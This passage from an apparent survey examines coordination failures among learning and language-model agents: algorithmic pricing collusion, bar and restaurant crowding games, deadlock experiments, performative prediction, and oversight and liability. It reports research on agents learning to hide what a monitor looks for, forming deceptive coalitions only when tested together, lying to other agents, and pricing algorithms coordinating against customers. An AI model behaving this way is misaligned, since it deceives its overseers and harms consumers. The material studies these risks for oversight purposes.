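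A year is short for Q-learning, the learning method used in many simulations. A Q-learning program keeps a table with a value for each price it could charge after each recent combination of prices, and updates the values from the profits it earns. Two stations with ten possible prices each can produce 100 combinations, so a program that remembers only the latest one needs 1,000 entries. If it had to try each entry 20 times and waited a day to see each result, it would need about 55 years. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) notes that learning in such simulations can take the equivalent of dozens of years, and attributes this to Q-learning ignoring the relationships between similar prices.

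The German software may have learned by a faster method. One product sold there, Pricecast Fuel, used neural networks that trained on past sales before they set any prices. But people could also have caused the delay. If the software followed a fixed rule of matching every price cut from the first day, the station owners using it might have needed a year to learn that cutting prices no longer paid.

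*Pricing Algorithms* (Friberg, 2025) uses data on which algorithm each Swedish petrol station used, and when, from 2021 to 2023. Only a handful used AI. They changed their prices much more often than before and charged relatively more during the afternoon rush, but their average margins were somewhat lower. Simple rule-based software was common, and in markets with two stations, algorithms responded to price cuts faster than people did. Fast matching therefore does not require AI, which makes it more plausible that some of the stations Assad and colleagues counted as adopters were using fixed rules.

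The lower Swedish margins are consistent with the German result. In small German markets, margins rose only where every station adopted, and Sweden had so few AI users that hardly any of its markets can have met that condition. Friberg's data identify adopters much more reliably than the German data do, but contain too few of them to test what happens when learning programs compete with one another.

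*Algorithmic Collusion of Pricing and Advertising on E-commerce Platforms* (2025) combines simulations with Amazon data to study sellers who choose both prices and advertising. When customers find it hard to search for alternatives, the sellers' learning algorithms can coordinate on prices below the competitive level.

### When rivals buy the same software

The German data also do not show whether competing stations used the same product. If they did, a single supplier might have coordinated them, for example by using confidential data from all its clients, without the stations' programs having to learn anything about one another. Clark and Ershov note that the two possibilities have different implications for policy, and suggest that competition authorities take a census of the software stations use. They also stress that they know of no direct evidence of anticompetitive behaviour by the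 software firms or petrol brands in their study.

*Premium, Regular, or Collusive?* (Oliveira Neto, 2026) describes a Brazilian investigation of Aprix, which sells pricing software to petrol stations. One Aprix brochure used the prisoner's dilemma to discuss price wars with customers. ArentFox Schiff's *California’s New Algorithmic Pricing Law Is Focus of Gas Station Antitrust Lawsuit* reports that drivers in California are accusing petrol stations of handing their pricing decisions to a common algorithm with access to confidential information. Neither case has yet established that the software raised prices. But investigators can demand contracts, code and internal messages, which would show far more directly than price records whether the programs learned to coordinate or their makers designed them to.

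## Trials of ways to improve coordination

Researchers have tried several ways to improve coordination among agents that share a bar, a road or a radio channel. Better coordination in these settings can benefit all the agents, whereas petrol stations that coordinate on price gain at their customers' expense.

### Assigned turns and shared signals

The Kolkata restaurant problem, named after the city's cheap lunch places, extends the bar problem to many venues. *N* people each choose one of *N* restaurants, and each restaurant has one meal. If several people turn up, the restaurant serves one of them at random and the others go hungry. When everyone chooses at random, a restaurant stays empty with probability (1 − 1/*N*)^*N*, which approaches 1/e, or about 37%, as *N* grows. Random choice therefore feeds about 63% of people, which *Statistical Mechanics of Competitive Resource Allocation using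 Agent-based Models* (2013) uses as the benchmark. In Polenakis and colleagues' version, nobody eats at a restaurant where two or more people turn up, so random choice feeds only about 37%.

*Achieving Maximum Utilization in Optimal Time for Learning or Convergence* (2023) points out that a dictator can fill every restaurant from the first day by sending each person to a different one. Moving each person to the next restaurant every day would also share out the good and bad ones. But the dictator must know everyone who wants lunch and have the power to make them obey.

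When two people repeatedly play a game in which they want to match but prefer different options, they typically alternate between the options without being told to. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that GPT-4 instead chose its own preferred option in every round, but that a prompting method called SCoT significantly improved coordination.

A traffic light can arrange turns among drivers who know nothing about each other. When two drivers reach a crossing, the light shows green to one and red to the other. Each expects the other to obey the light, so the one who sees red does best to wait and the one who sees green does best to go. This is a correlated equilibrium, like the shared coin toss for the one-seat bar.

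Cigler and Faltings (2013), in *Decentralized Anti-coordination Through Multi-agent Learning*, showed that agents can learn to coordinate using a signal that means nothing at first. They studied *N* devices sharing *C* radio channels, where two devices that transmit on the same channel both fail. In every round, all the devices observe the same random number from 0 to *K* − 1, which might come from a clock or the decimals of a share price. Each device has a table that lists either a channel or "silent" for each number. At first, every entry is a random channel. After a collision, each device involved changes its entry for that number to "silent" with probability *p*. A silent device listens to a random channel and, if that channel is free, enters it in the table for that number.

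Suppose Ana and Ben use this method for the one-seat bar, with *p* = ½. On the first night when the number is 0, both go. There is an even chance that exactly one of them then gives up, and the other gets the seat whenever the number is 0 from then on. If neither gives up, they collide again the next time the number is 0. If both give up, both find the seat empty that next time and then come back. Settling who gets the seat takes two and a half such nights on average. They settle the number 1 separately, so there is an even chance that the other person gets the seat on those nights.

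Cigler and Faltings took the idea from Cavagna's minority game, where agents coordinated using an invented history. They proved that the devices eventually fill every channel without collisions, and that the expected time grows only with the logarithm of the number of devices. To measure fairness, they used the Jain index, which is 1 if all devices get equal access and *C*/*N* if the same *C* devices always get it. They calculated it as

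*CK* / (*CK* + *N* − *C*).

For a bar with 60 numbered seats and 100 people, the index is 0.6 with one signal value and about 0.94 with ten.

Changes in the population upset the arrangement. In one set of simulations, a single channel had few users at first and others joined one by one. The last quarter to join ended up with about 4.5 times as much access as the first quarter if newcomers began by trying every slot, and about a fifth as much if they began cautiously. In another simulation, 32 devices shared one channel and used 32 signal values. Performance fell to the level of random access when each device had a one-in-a-thousand chance per round of losing its table and starting again. Errors in reading the shared number did less harm, reducing throughput only when about one reading in ten was wrong.

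A device that never backs off can keep the channel, as in strategic teaching. Cigler and Faltings therefore assume that agents are willing to cooperate, and suggest a cost for using the channel as a deterrent. They also report that Wang and colleagues used the method in a real wireless network, with the transmitted data as the shared signal, and achieved two to three times the throughput of random access.

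Other researchers have extended shared signals to different kinds of learners. *Learning Efficient Correlated Equilibria* (2015) derives a learning rule for agents that see only their own actions, their own payoffs and a shared random signal. *Signal Instructed Coordination in Cooperative Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2019) adds shared signals, and an incentive to use the signals, to the training of programs that learn by trial and error.

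### Limiting what agents see

A random number carries no information about the other agents. Ilami and Heydari tested what happens when agents can see one another's past choices. Ten identical agents running a small model, Qwen 2.5 with 7 billion parameters, played six games of 20 rounds. By default, an agent saw its own history and an anonymous summary of the last round, such as attendance at the bar. The researchers then added up to 90 links, each of which let one agent see another's past choices. With 90 links, everyone saw everyone. There were 1,080 episodes in all, 12 for each condition. The table shows the group's total payoff, with later rounds counting slightly less:

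| Game | No links | 90 links |
|---|---|---|
| **Trying an unknown option that may benefit all** | 1,823 | 2,031 |
| **Guessing numbers that add up to a hidden target** | −8,640 | −5,665 |
| **Hunting a stag, which takes all ten agents** | 2,082 | 2,408 |
| **Contributing to a public good** | 9,299 | 5,514 |
| **Contributing towards a threshold** | 3,628 | 2,793 |
| **Going to a bar with room for six** | 192 | 125 |

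Information helped in the number-guessing game and the search for a better option, where individual and group interests broadly agree. It made no significant difference in the stag hunt. It hurt in the two contribution games, where agents can free-ride, and in the bar game, where too many can turn up.

The decline at the bar was not steady. The total was 196 with 25 links and 154 with 70. The total also depended on who saw whom. With 40 links, it was 163 when a few agents had many connections and 110 when the agents formed two tight groups joined by a narrow bridge.

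These totals are all low. Going to the bar paid 10 if at most six agents went and −2 if more did, while staying home paid 1. If each agent had gone independently with probability 0.6, the total would have been about 375, and if all had stayed home every time, about 128. Even without links, the agents did much worse than they would have by choosing at random in this way, and with 90 links they did no better than if they had all stayed home.

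The experiment also used only one model and one crowding game, and the bar prompt included the line "you generally want to go". In other experiments, seeing individual choices helped some of Duffy and Hopkins' groups settle into different roles and helped Yao and colleagues' larger groups cooperate. This information may help agents who use it to settle into such roles and hurt those who only react to the latest round. Duffy and Hopkins' players also had 100 rounds to form habits, compared with 20 in this experiment.

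### Charging for a place

A congestion charge makes customers pay for the crowding they impose on others. In Farago and colleagues' version of the bar, 100 people who each go with probability 0.5 gain 47.8 in total, or about 0.96 per visit, but that gain tempts them to go more often. A charge of about 0.96 per visit removes the temptation, so the bar would be overcrowded on about 2% of nights instead of nearly half.

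The customers, however, would pay about 47.8 in charges, which is their entire gain. They would be better off only if the bar returned the money, for example by paying everyone an equal share whether or not they come. To set the right charge, the bar must also know its capacity, the number of potential customers and how much they value an uncrowded evening.

A fixed charge for going does not stop herding. In the model of a crowd that overcorrects, the charge lowers the attendance at which going and staying home are equally good, but people react as strongly as before to deviations from that level.

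Polenakis and colleagues consider a bar that adjusts its prices as it learns. Each week the bar chooses a discount, and customers decide whether to come based on the price and on whom they saw there before. They see only some of the other visitors, and nobody when they stay home. If *K* people come, each gains *U*(*K*) minus the price, where *U*(*K*) is the value of an evening with that many people. Adding the customers' gains to the bar's profit gives

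total welfare = *K* × *U*(*K*) − the bar's costs.

The price cancels out of total welfare because it only moves money from the customers to the bar, so it can improve welfare only by changing attendance. A bar that cares only about profit may charge too much and keep people away when there is room for them. Polenakis and colleagues suggest that flexible prices could help where attendance swings widely but might only do harm where customers already coordinate well.

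If the bar and its customers both learn, attendance could also swing in new ways. A discount draws a crowd, the crowd puts people off, and the bar responds to the empty seats with another discount. Customers who understand the bar's algorithm might also change their behaviour to get lower prices. Polenakis and colleagues offer no simulation, data or proof of convergence, so nobody has yet shown that such a bar would do better than one with fixed prices.

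### Diversity and slower adaptation

In theory, differences between agents make their choices less correlated, and slower learning prevents overshooting if the learning rate is low enough for the size of the crowd. Simulations of the Kolkata problem offer some evidence on slower adaptation. In *The Kolkata Paise Restaurant Problem and Resource Utilization* (2007), neither following nor avoiding the crowd improved on random choice, and some simple learning rules did worse. Results could improve if people who had eaten returned to the same restaurant the next day.

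*Statistics of the Kolkata Paise Restaurant Problem* (2010) tested a rule under which people are less likely to return to a restaurant the more crowded it was. If each of *n* people returns with probability 1/*n*, on average one of them comes back. A rule of this kind filled as many as 80% of places. *Achieving Maximum Utilization in Optimal Time for Learning or Convergence* describes a greedier way of avoiding crowds that fills every place, but takes about e × *N* days for *N* restaurants. With 100 restaurants, that is around 272 days, and it can take longer.

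Enumula and Rao (2008), in *The Potluck Problem*, simulated 100 agents who each decide how much food to bring to a weekly dinner. In one version, agents assumed that total demand would be the same as the week before. In the other, they combined several predictors, such as a ten-week average, and gave more weight to those that had been accurate. Over 1,000 dinners, the shortage or excess was 22.6% smaller on average when agents combined predictors.

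This result is weak evidence about herding, because the agents were forecasting appetites, which do not depend on anyone's forecast. If total appetite varies independently from week to week, forecasting the ten-week average instead of last week's figure reduces the typical error by about 26% even for a single agent. The list of predictors also included an oracle that gave consumption. A better test would use the bar, where the agents' forecasts affect attendance, and vary the agents' diversity and speed separately.

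Among language-model agents, mixing models made choices only partly independent, and private random numbers did not reliably stop copies from crowding together.

### Talking before choosing

Agents who can talk could agree to take different roles. Hasan and BusiReddyGari (2026), in *DPBench*, tested this with the dining philosophers, a classic problem in computing. Five agents sit around a table with one fork between each pair of neighbours, and each needs both adjacent forks to eat. If all five pick up the fork on their left, nobody can eat, which is called a deadlock. When agents acted simultaneously without talking, deadlock occurred in 25% of episodes with GPT-5.2 and 90% with Gemini 2.5 Flash, compared with 13% when agents acted at random. Hasan and BusiReddyGari then tried several changes with Gemini:

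| Change | Deadlock | Meals per step |
|---|---|---|
| **None** | 90% | 0.15 |
| **One round of messages** | 87% | 0.14 |
| **Three rounds of messages** | 0% | 0.56 |
| **Five rounds of messages** | 5% | 0.53 |
| **Instruction to vary when to pick up forks** | 0% | 0.28 |
| **Instruction on which fork to take first** | 0% | 0.73 |

One round was probably not enough because all the agents announced their plans at once and could not revise them after hearing the others. Three rounds gave them time to agree on different actions but required four to five times as many calls to the model. The instruction on which fork to take first needed no extra calls and produced the most meals. Even-numbered agents took the right fork first and odd-numbered agents took the left. Some neighbours therefore reached for the same fork, so the five agents could not each end up holding one fork. Each zero in the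 table comes from only 20 episodes, so the true rate could be as high as 16%.

In *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (Lorè, Zhu and Heydari, 2026), pairs of agents running small models exchanged one-sentence messages before each of ten rounds. Across four games, agents changed their choice from one round to the next 63.8% of the time without messages and 18.9% of the time with them. But messages significantly increased switching in five of 96 combinations of model, game and setting.

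One of the games, Snowdrift, rewards agents for choosing differently. An agent who chooses B earns 5 if the other chooses A and nothing if the other chooses B. An agent who chooses A earns 3 if the other chooses A and 1 if the other chooses B. Without messages, about 86% of pairs running Qwen switched together every round, both choosing A and then both choosing B, like a crowd that fills the bar one week and stays away the next. With messages, agents more often settled on A together and earned more. But two agents who both choose A earn 6 in total, the same as two who choose differently. In the one-seat bar, no shared choice does as well as choosing differently, so the experiment does not show that talking helps agents divide roles.

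Communication can also fail because an agent lies. In *Byzantine Cheap Talk*, El Mir, Takáč and Lahlou (2026) had four agents each announce one word and then choose whether to hunt a stag or a hare. An agent that hunted the stag got 10 if all four did and nothing otherwise, while an agent that hunted a hare always got 3. All four hunted the stag in 77% of rounds. The researchers then made one agent always announce "stag" and hunt a hare, so the stag hunt always failed. After seeing this happen in the first round, the other agents still chose the stag 43% of the time in the second.

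In another test with no planted liar, agents could see only their two neighbours' messages. All four hunted the stag in 5% of rounds when the prompt mentioned this restriction and in 100% when it did not. El Mir and colleagues suggest that the agents worried about players whose messages they could not see. But the shorter prompts, which did not mention the restriction, also left out the number of players. When everyone could see every message, cooperation was 70% with the fuller prompt and 100% with the shorter one, so the wording affected cooperation even without the restriction.

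### What each remedy requires

The remedies differ in how much the designer must know and in what the designer must be able to control:

| Remedy | The designer must know | The designer must control |
|---|---|---|
| **Assigned turns** | Who the agents are and how many places there are | Access to the places |
| **Learned shared signal** | Roughly how many signal values fairness requires | A signal all can see, and each agent's learning rule |
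| **Limited information** | How agents will react to what they see | What agents can see |
| **Congestion charge** | Capacity, demand and the value of a place | Payment |
| **Slower learning** | How many agents are learning and how strongly they react | Each agent's learning rate |
| **Diversity** | How correlated the agents' harmful choices are | Which models or rules agents use |
| **Talking** | How many rounds the agents need to agree | A channel, and time before agents act |

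An operator who runs all the agents can number them and write a rule into their prompts that assigns turns. When agents have different owners, assigned turns still work if whoever runs the resource controls access, as with a booking system that admits only people with a reservation. A congestion charge also works across owners because it changes the gain from using the resource. Both methods require an authority that agents cannot avoid.

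A shared signal needs less authority, but an owner could gain by programming an agent never to give way while the others are learning. An access point or charging station could prevent this by counting each agent's successes and shutting out those that take more than their share. Limiting information is harder to enforce because owners may find out elsewhere what others did.

Owners have little reason to slow their own agents down. Slowing one agent hardly reduces the swings in a large crowd, but its owner bears all the losses from reacting late. Owners also have little reason to choose different models if each prefers the strongest one. An owner would gain by leaving a model that too many rivals use, as in Chong and colleagues' minority game, but only if the owner could tell how many use it.

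Agents' announcements are least reliable when agents gain from misleading one another. In the bar problem, everyone who wants to go also wants the others to stay home, so each has a reason to announce "I'm going" even if it isn't true. In Sundali and Seale's experiment, fining people for not doing what they had announced made them more truthful, but collecting fines also requires an authority over all the owners.

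## What an overseer can forecast and check

Most ways of improving coordination need an overseer, anyone responsible for a population of agents, such as its operator, a market supervisor or a regulator. The overseer has to forecast how the population will behave and then check whether the forecast was right. If the agents see the forecast, they may react to it and make it wrong.

### Forecasts that change the outcome

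In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that economic forecasting is impossible because people react to forecasts. A forecaster could allow for these reactions, but people would then react to the corrected forecast, and so on without end. In *The Predictability of Social Events* (1954), Grunberg and Modigliani showed that a public forecast can come true even when people react to it. Herbert Simon reached the same conclusion about election forecasts that year.

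Let *x* be the forecast share of people who will come to the bar, and *R*(*x*) the share who come after seeing the forecast. The forecast is correct if *R*(*x*) = *x*. A forecast of 0% can't be too high and a forecast of 100% can't be too low, so the gap *R*(*x*) − *x* is at least zero when *x* is 0% and at most zero when *x* is 100%. If *R* is continuous, meaning that it never jumps, the gap must be zero for at least one forecast, which is therefore correct. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) illustrates this with a square whose diagonal marks the correct forecasts. A line drawn from the left edge to the right edge without lifting the pencil must touch the diagonal.

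In Arthur's bar problem, no attendance forecast posted on the door can be correct if everyone believes it. Any forecast below 60 brings all 100 people, and any forecast of 60 or more brings nobody. Because attendance jumps from 100 to 0 at that point, attendance minus the forecast goes from +41 at a forecast of 59 to −60 at a forecast of 60 without ever being zero.

Gradual reactions restore a correct forecast. Suppose people differ in how much crowding they mind. Everyone comes if the sign reads 40 or less, nobody comes if it reads 90 or more, and in between each extra person on the sign keeps two people at home. For a forecast of *F* in that range, attendance is

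180 − 2*F*,

so a sign that reads 60 brings exactly 60 people. Distrust alone would not have this effect. If only 40 people believe the sign and 36 of the others come anyway, attendance is 76 or 36, and again no number is right.

A correct forecast can exist and still be hard to find. Suppose the owner posts a forecast of 50 and 80 people come. If the owner keeps posting the latest attendance as the next forecast, 80 draws only 20 people, 20 draws all 100, and 100 draws nobody. If the owner instead moves the forecast only halfway towards the latest attendance each time, it goes 50, 65, 57.5, 61.25 and so on, approaching the correct forecast of 60.

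Machine-learning researchers study this problem as performative prediction. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) describes it as a cycle in which developers fit a model, people react to it, and the data shift. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner give a condition under which repeated refitting settles. For a single published number judged by its squared error, this condition holds if raising the forecast by one unit changes the outcome by less than one unit. At the gradual bar the outcome changes by two units, so full corrections make the error grow. Even a forecast that has settled is best only for the data it helped to produce, and a different forecast might have led to smaller errors.

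The forecaster must also know how people will react. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, points out that Grunberg and Modigliani's forecaster must even know how far people believe the forecast. In Palacio-Vera's own model, a correct public forecast is possible without that knowledge if enough people act contrary to what they expect of others, as bar customers do. But this result depends on people correcting their expectations in a way that leads to a stable equilibrium, which doesn't happen when crowds overcorrect. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that even in well-behaved model economies, a statistically correct public forecast may not exist unless it is based on a very narrow class of data.

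### Random and conditional forecasts

Even when people's reactions to a forecast change abruptly, a forecaster can be right on average by randomising the forecast. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) proves that efficient algorithms can find such forecasts, and that they can be useless. At Arthur's bar, suppose a sign forecasts attendance of 59 on 59.4% of nights and 60 on the others. All 100 people come when it reads 59, and nobody comes when it reads 60. The average forecast and average attendance are both 59.4, but the sign is wrong by 41 or 60 every night.

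In Perdomo's example, an event's probability is always one percentage point above the forecast if the forecast is 50% or less, and one point below it otherwise. A random mix of forecasts close to 50% passes any test that treats nearly equal forecasts nearly alike, but its average squared error is about 0.25. A forecast of 0% or 100% would have an average squared error of only 0.01, because it would make the outcome almost certain. A forecaster rewarded for accuracy may therefore have an incentive to steer people towards a predictable outcome, even if that outcome is bad.

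*Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) suggests forecasting what will happen under each possible response. Suppose authorities impose social distancing whenever the forecast probability of many Covid cases is above one half, and distancing always works. A high forecast prevents the cases and a low one lets them happen, so no single forecast is correct. But a forecast of many cases without distancing and few with it is correct whatever the authorities do.

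An operator of charging stations could likewise publish the expected queue with and without an extra station open. The method works only if the condition covers every way the forecast affects the outcome. At the bar, the condition would have to be the customers' own choices, so a forecast of attendance would only restate the condition. Boeken and colleagues also show that the usual ways of paying forecasters for accuracy can fail to reward correct forecasts, even conditional ones.

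An overseer who doesn't need to publish the forecast can avoid the problem by keeping it private. The distribution is then often the easiest thing to forecast, as with Fogel and colleagues' Markov chain.

### Testing agents alone and together

Developers usually test agents one at a time. Imagine two populations of 100 customers. In one, each customer goes to the bar with probability 0.6, using a private random number. In the other, everyone looks at the same coloured light, which is green on a random 60% of nights, and goes when it is green. A tester puts one customer at a time into a simulated bar with 99 others who choose at random. The light reveals nothing about those 99, so customers from both populations go equally often and earn the same on average. The differences appear only when each population fills its own bar:

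| | Private random numbers | Shared light |
|---|---|---|
| **Nights each customer goes** | 60% | 60% |
| **Average attendance** | 60 | 60 |
| **Standard deviation of attendance** | 4.9 | 49 |
| **Average number of people over capacity** | 2 | 24 |

A tester could tell the populations apart by testing two customers side by side for 20 nights. Two who follow the light always make the same choice, while two who choose independently would match on all 20 nights in only about one of 500,000 tests. The tester could then confirm the cause by giving each customer a separate light, which would cut the standard deviation to 4.9.

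*SoK* (2026), a review of security research on language-model agents, recommends this kind of comparison, which keeps the group and changes only the relation under study. A group failure might have happened without interaction, become worse because of it, or happened only because of it, and telling these cases apart requires different comparisons. The review found that evaluations often show a failure without isolating what interaction contributed, and that records of the agents' actions rarely establish the cause. Similarly, *Agentic Microphysics* (2026) argues that agents that avoid deceptive coalitions when tested alone may form them in some communication networks.

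Joint tests also have limits. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) recommends starting with a few agents in a closed environment, adding complexity gradually, and introducing faults such as delayed replies and missing agents. It also describes a wide gap between such tests and real use. The agents and the links between them change after deployment, the agents adapt to one another, and repeated runs are expensive. If a group failure occurs once in 1,000 runs, a tester needs about 3,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

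A test with few agents can also miss problems that appear in a larger population. If the correlation between any two agents' choices is 0.01, the variance of total demand in a test with ten agents is only 9% higher than if they chose independently. With 10,000 agents, it is about 100 times as high as if they chose independently. The crowd that learns at a rate of 1% and becomes unstable at about 830 members would pass a test with 400. A simulation can find such thresholds only if the researchers vary the population size, and the results apply only if the simulated agents react like the real ones.

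### What to measure after deployment

An overseer who sees only total attendance can still detect weak correlation between customers' choices. With 10,000 customers, a correlation of 0.01 between each pair would show up in the totals within a few weeks, whereas detecting it by watching two customers would take about 40,000 weeks. If 100 people chose independently, each coming with probability 0.6, at least 80 would come only about once in 60,000 weeks, so a single such night is strong evidence that their choices are correlated or their habits have changed.

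An overseer can't tell from totals why the agents moved together. They may share a model, or they may have reacted to the same rain or news. Ross and colleagues removed the effect of known influences before measuring correlation, but this helps only with influences the overseer has thought of. Ilami and Heydari used records of individual choices to test whether agents responded to the peers they could see. In the bar game, agents tended to avoid what those peers had just done, and in the other five games they tended to imitate it. This test requires individual records, which an overseer may have no right to collect when the agents belong to different owners.

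Demand is informative only when compared with capacity, and capacity can disappear, as buy orders for the E-mini did during the flash crash. An overseer should record unused capacity as well as overloads.

Reid and colleagues warn that if developers train agents on a monitor's scores, the agents may learn to hide what the monitor looks for. They recommend keeping those scores out of training. A monitor that is itself a language model may miss the same problems the agents miss. Human reviewers can become overloaded or start to approve everything. Reid and colleagues suggest testing reviewers by adding known errors to the material they review and counting how many they catch.

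### Early-warning signs

Some systems recover more slowly from small disturbances as they approach the point where they become unstable. Rising variance and stronger correlation between successive observations can therefore serve as warnings. The model of a crowd that overcorrects shows how this could work. Near equilibrium, each week's deviation is the previous one multiplied by 1 − *ab*(1 − *b*), where *a* combines the size of the crowd with its learning rate. Suppose small random shocks also hit attendance every week. With *b* = 0.6, the crowd becomes unstable at about *a* = 8.3:

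| *a* | Correlation between successive deviations | Standard deviation of attendance ÷ standard deviation of the shocks |
|---|---|---|
| **4** | 0.04 | 1.0 |
| **7** | −0.68 | 1.4 |
| **8** | −0.92 | 2.6 |

If the crowd grew slowly, the overseer would see attendance alternate more and more regularly between too high and too low, and could act in time.

The warning fails if the change is sudden. If a popular new app raised *a* from 4 to 9 overnight, the earlier record would contain no sign of trouble. It also fails when the danger doesn't come from overcorrection. Ross and colleagues' simulated traders always traded in the right direction under neutral commentary, so an overseer could not have told from their record how badly they would do once every comment misled them.

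False alarms are just as serious. Attendance in Zambrano's rerun of Arthur's program kept jumping across its median for 10,000 weeks, and no collapse followed. In real markets, conditions on an August afternoon in 2011 looked much like the build-up to the flash crash, but no crash followed. Because crashes are so rare, even an accurate indicator would give mostly false alarms. Suppose a crash happens on one day in 1,000, and an indicator gives warning of 90% of crashes but also sounds on 5% of ordinary days. Fewer than one alarm in 50 would then be followed by a crash. Such an alarm might justify a closer look or a temporary limit on trading, but hardly a shutdown.

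### What institutions advise

One of the most detailed assessments is *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), published by the Cooperative AI Foundation. It distinguishes three kinds of failure: agents with the same goal fail to coordinate, agents with different goals come into conflict, or agents that should compete collude. It also lists seven factors that make such failures more likely, including unstable dynamics such as feedback loops and chaos. Hammond, Chan and colleagues cite the flash crash as an example of a feedback loop, but say that, to their knowledge, nobody has yet seen chaotic dynamics in the most advanced AI systems.

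For safety-critical systems, Hammond and colleagues suggest that regulators could require agents to pause or return to earlier strategies when their behaviour crosses set limits. Regulators might also limit how many agents interact, how much and how often they learn, and whether they update at the same time. Joint tests would require developers to cooperate, which commercial secrecy may discourage, so Hammond and colleagues suggest that governments help through AI safety institutes.

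Reid and colleagues at the Gradient Institute wrote their August 2026 report for the Australian government, which published it under the name of its AI Safety Institute. They distinguish three situations by who has the power to act. A company that runs all the agents can test, limit or stop the whole system. Companies that share a platform depend on its rules. On the open internet, nobody has authority over every agent, so safety depends on voluntary standards and shared infrastructure. The report makes no policy recommendations and does not commit the government to anything.

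Both reports recommend testing agents together, but neither requires it. The methods are also still immature. Reid and colleagues list standards for evaluating groups of agents as an open problem, and in September 2026 *SoK* concluded that measuring the effects of interaction is an open problem too.

Financial authorities have gone further. Under rules that took effect in 2013, US stock exchanges halt trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls 7% below the previous day's close, halt it again at 13%, and close for the day at 20%. These halts, known as circuit breakers, apply whether people, fixed rules or learning programs cause the fall.

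### The case for existing tools

The best argument that overseers need no special theory of inductive agents is that they can use circuit breakers without making a forecast, having access to anyone's software or agreeing about causes. Rate limits and caps on the number of agents are similarly general, and Reid and colleagues recommend caps for agents that can launch other agents. They also note that many practices carry over from human organisations, including minimal permissions, separation of duties, audit trails and checks on suppliers. On the view that no special theory is needed, liability deals with the rest by making owners pay for the harm their agents cause.

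The five-second halt in 2010 supports this case to some extent, since E-mini prices steadied after it. A halt gives buyers time to return and people time to correct a faulty program, but it does not change what the agents have learned. If the bar with *a* = 20 closed for a month and its customers kept the same weights, they would resume their four-week cycle when it reopened. Agents who know what triggers a halt can also change their behaviour before it happens. China introduced a circuit breaker in January 2016 and suspended it within a week, after it ended trading early on two of the first four days. Critics said investors had rushed to sell before the halt.

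Limits on updating can help more when a crowd overcorrects. At *a* = 12 and *b* = 0.6, each deviation from equilibrium is about 1.9 times the previous one, in the opposite direction. If only half the customers revise their choices each week, and they react only to the latest attendance, the multiplier falls to 0.44 and the crowd settles. The same limit would fail at *a* = 20, where the multiplier would still be 1.4, so the overseer needs to know roughly how strongly the crowd reacts.

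Halts and rate limits do not address harm that builds up gradually. Margins at German petrol stations rose without a crash that could trigger a halt, and agents that leave half a resource unused never exceed a cap. Existing tools are a sensible minimum against sudden failures, but an overseer also needs group-level measurements to set the limits and notice slower problems.

### Who is answerable

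Liability is hardest to apply when every agent did what its owner could reasonably want. In *Draining the Energy Commons*, for example, the agents kept their own operations running and together overused a shared reserve. At the bar with the shared light, all 100 customers come on a green night. If any one of them had stayed home, the other 99 would still have come, so no single customer's choice determined whether the bar was overcrowded.

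Hammond and colleagues identify two legal difficulties. The first is that liability often depends on someone having failed to take reasonable care, and courts have decided few cases about what developers and users should expect of AI agents. The second is that even if it is clear who is responsible for each agent, the law must still divide responsibility among several parties. The existing doctrine of joint and several liability could help with the second. It allows a victim to recover the full amount from any one of the responsible parties, who can then seek contributions from the others, but it doesn't help if none of them failed in a duty.

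If a green night causes $1,000 of harm, dividing the cost equally among the 100 owners means each pays $10. This would compensate the victims but might not prevent another such night. An owner who reprogrammed one agent to stay home would shrink the crowd by one person and might gain nothing unless others did the same. The supplier of the light could prevent nearly all of the harm by giving customers different signals, as could the bar by issuing tickets.

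This is a reason to give duties to whoever can change what the agents have in common or control access to the resource. Owners can still be responsible for what they can do alone, such as keeping records, identifying their agents and stopping them when ordered to. Reid and colleagues likewise want an identifiable person or organisation to answer for each agent, because dismissal and legal penalties do not deter software.

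A supplier can reasonably be held responsible for a group failure only if it could have known how widely its product was used. Hammond and colleagues suggest public "ecosystem graphs" that record which products depend on which models and data. Information about past failures is also scarce. Reid and colleagues report that incident databases mainly contain harms that became public, while companies don't disclose most of the failures they discover internally.
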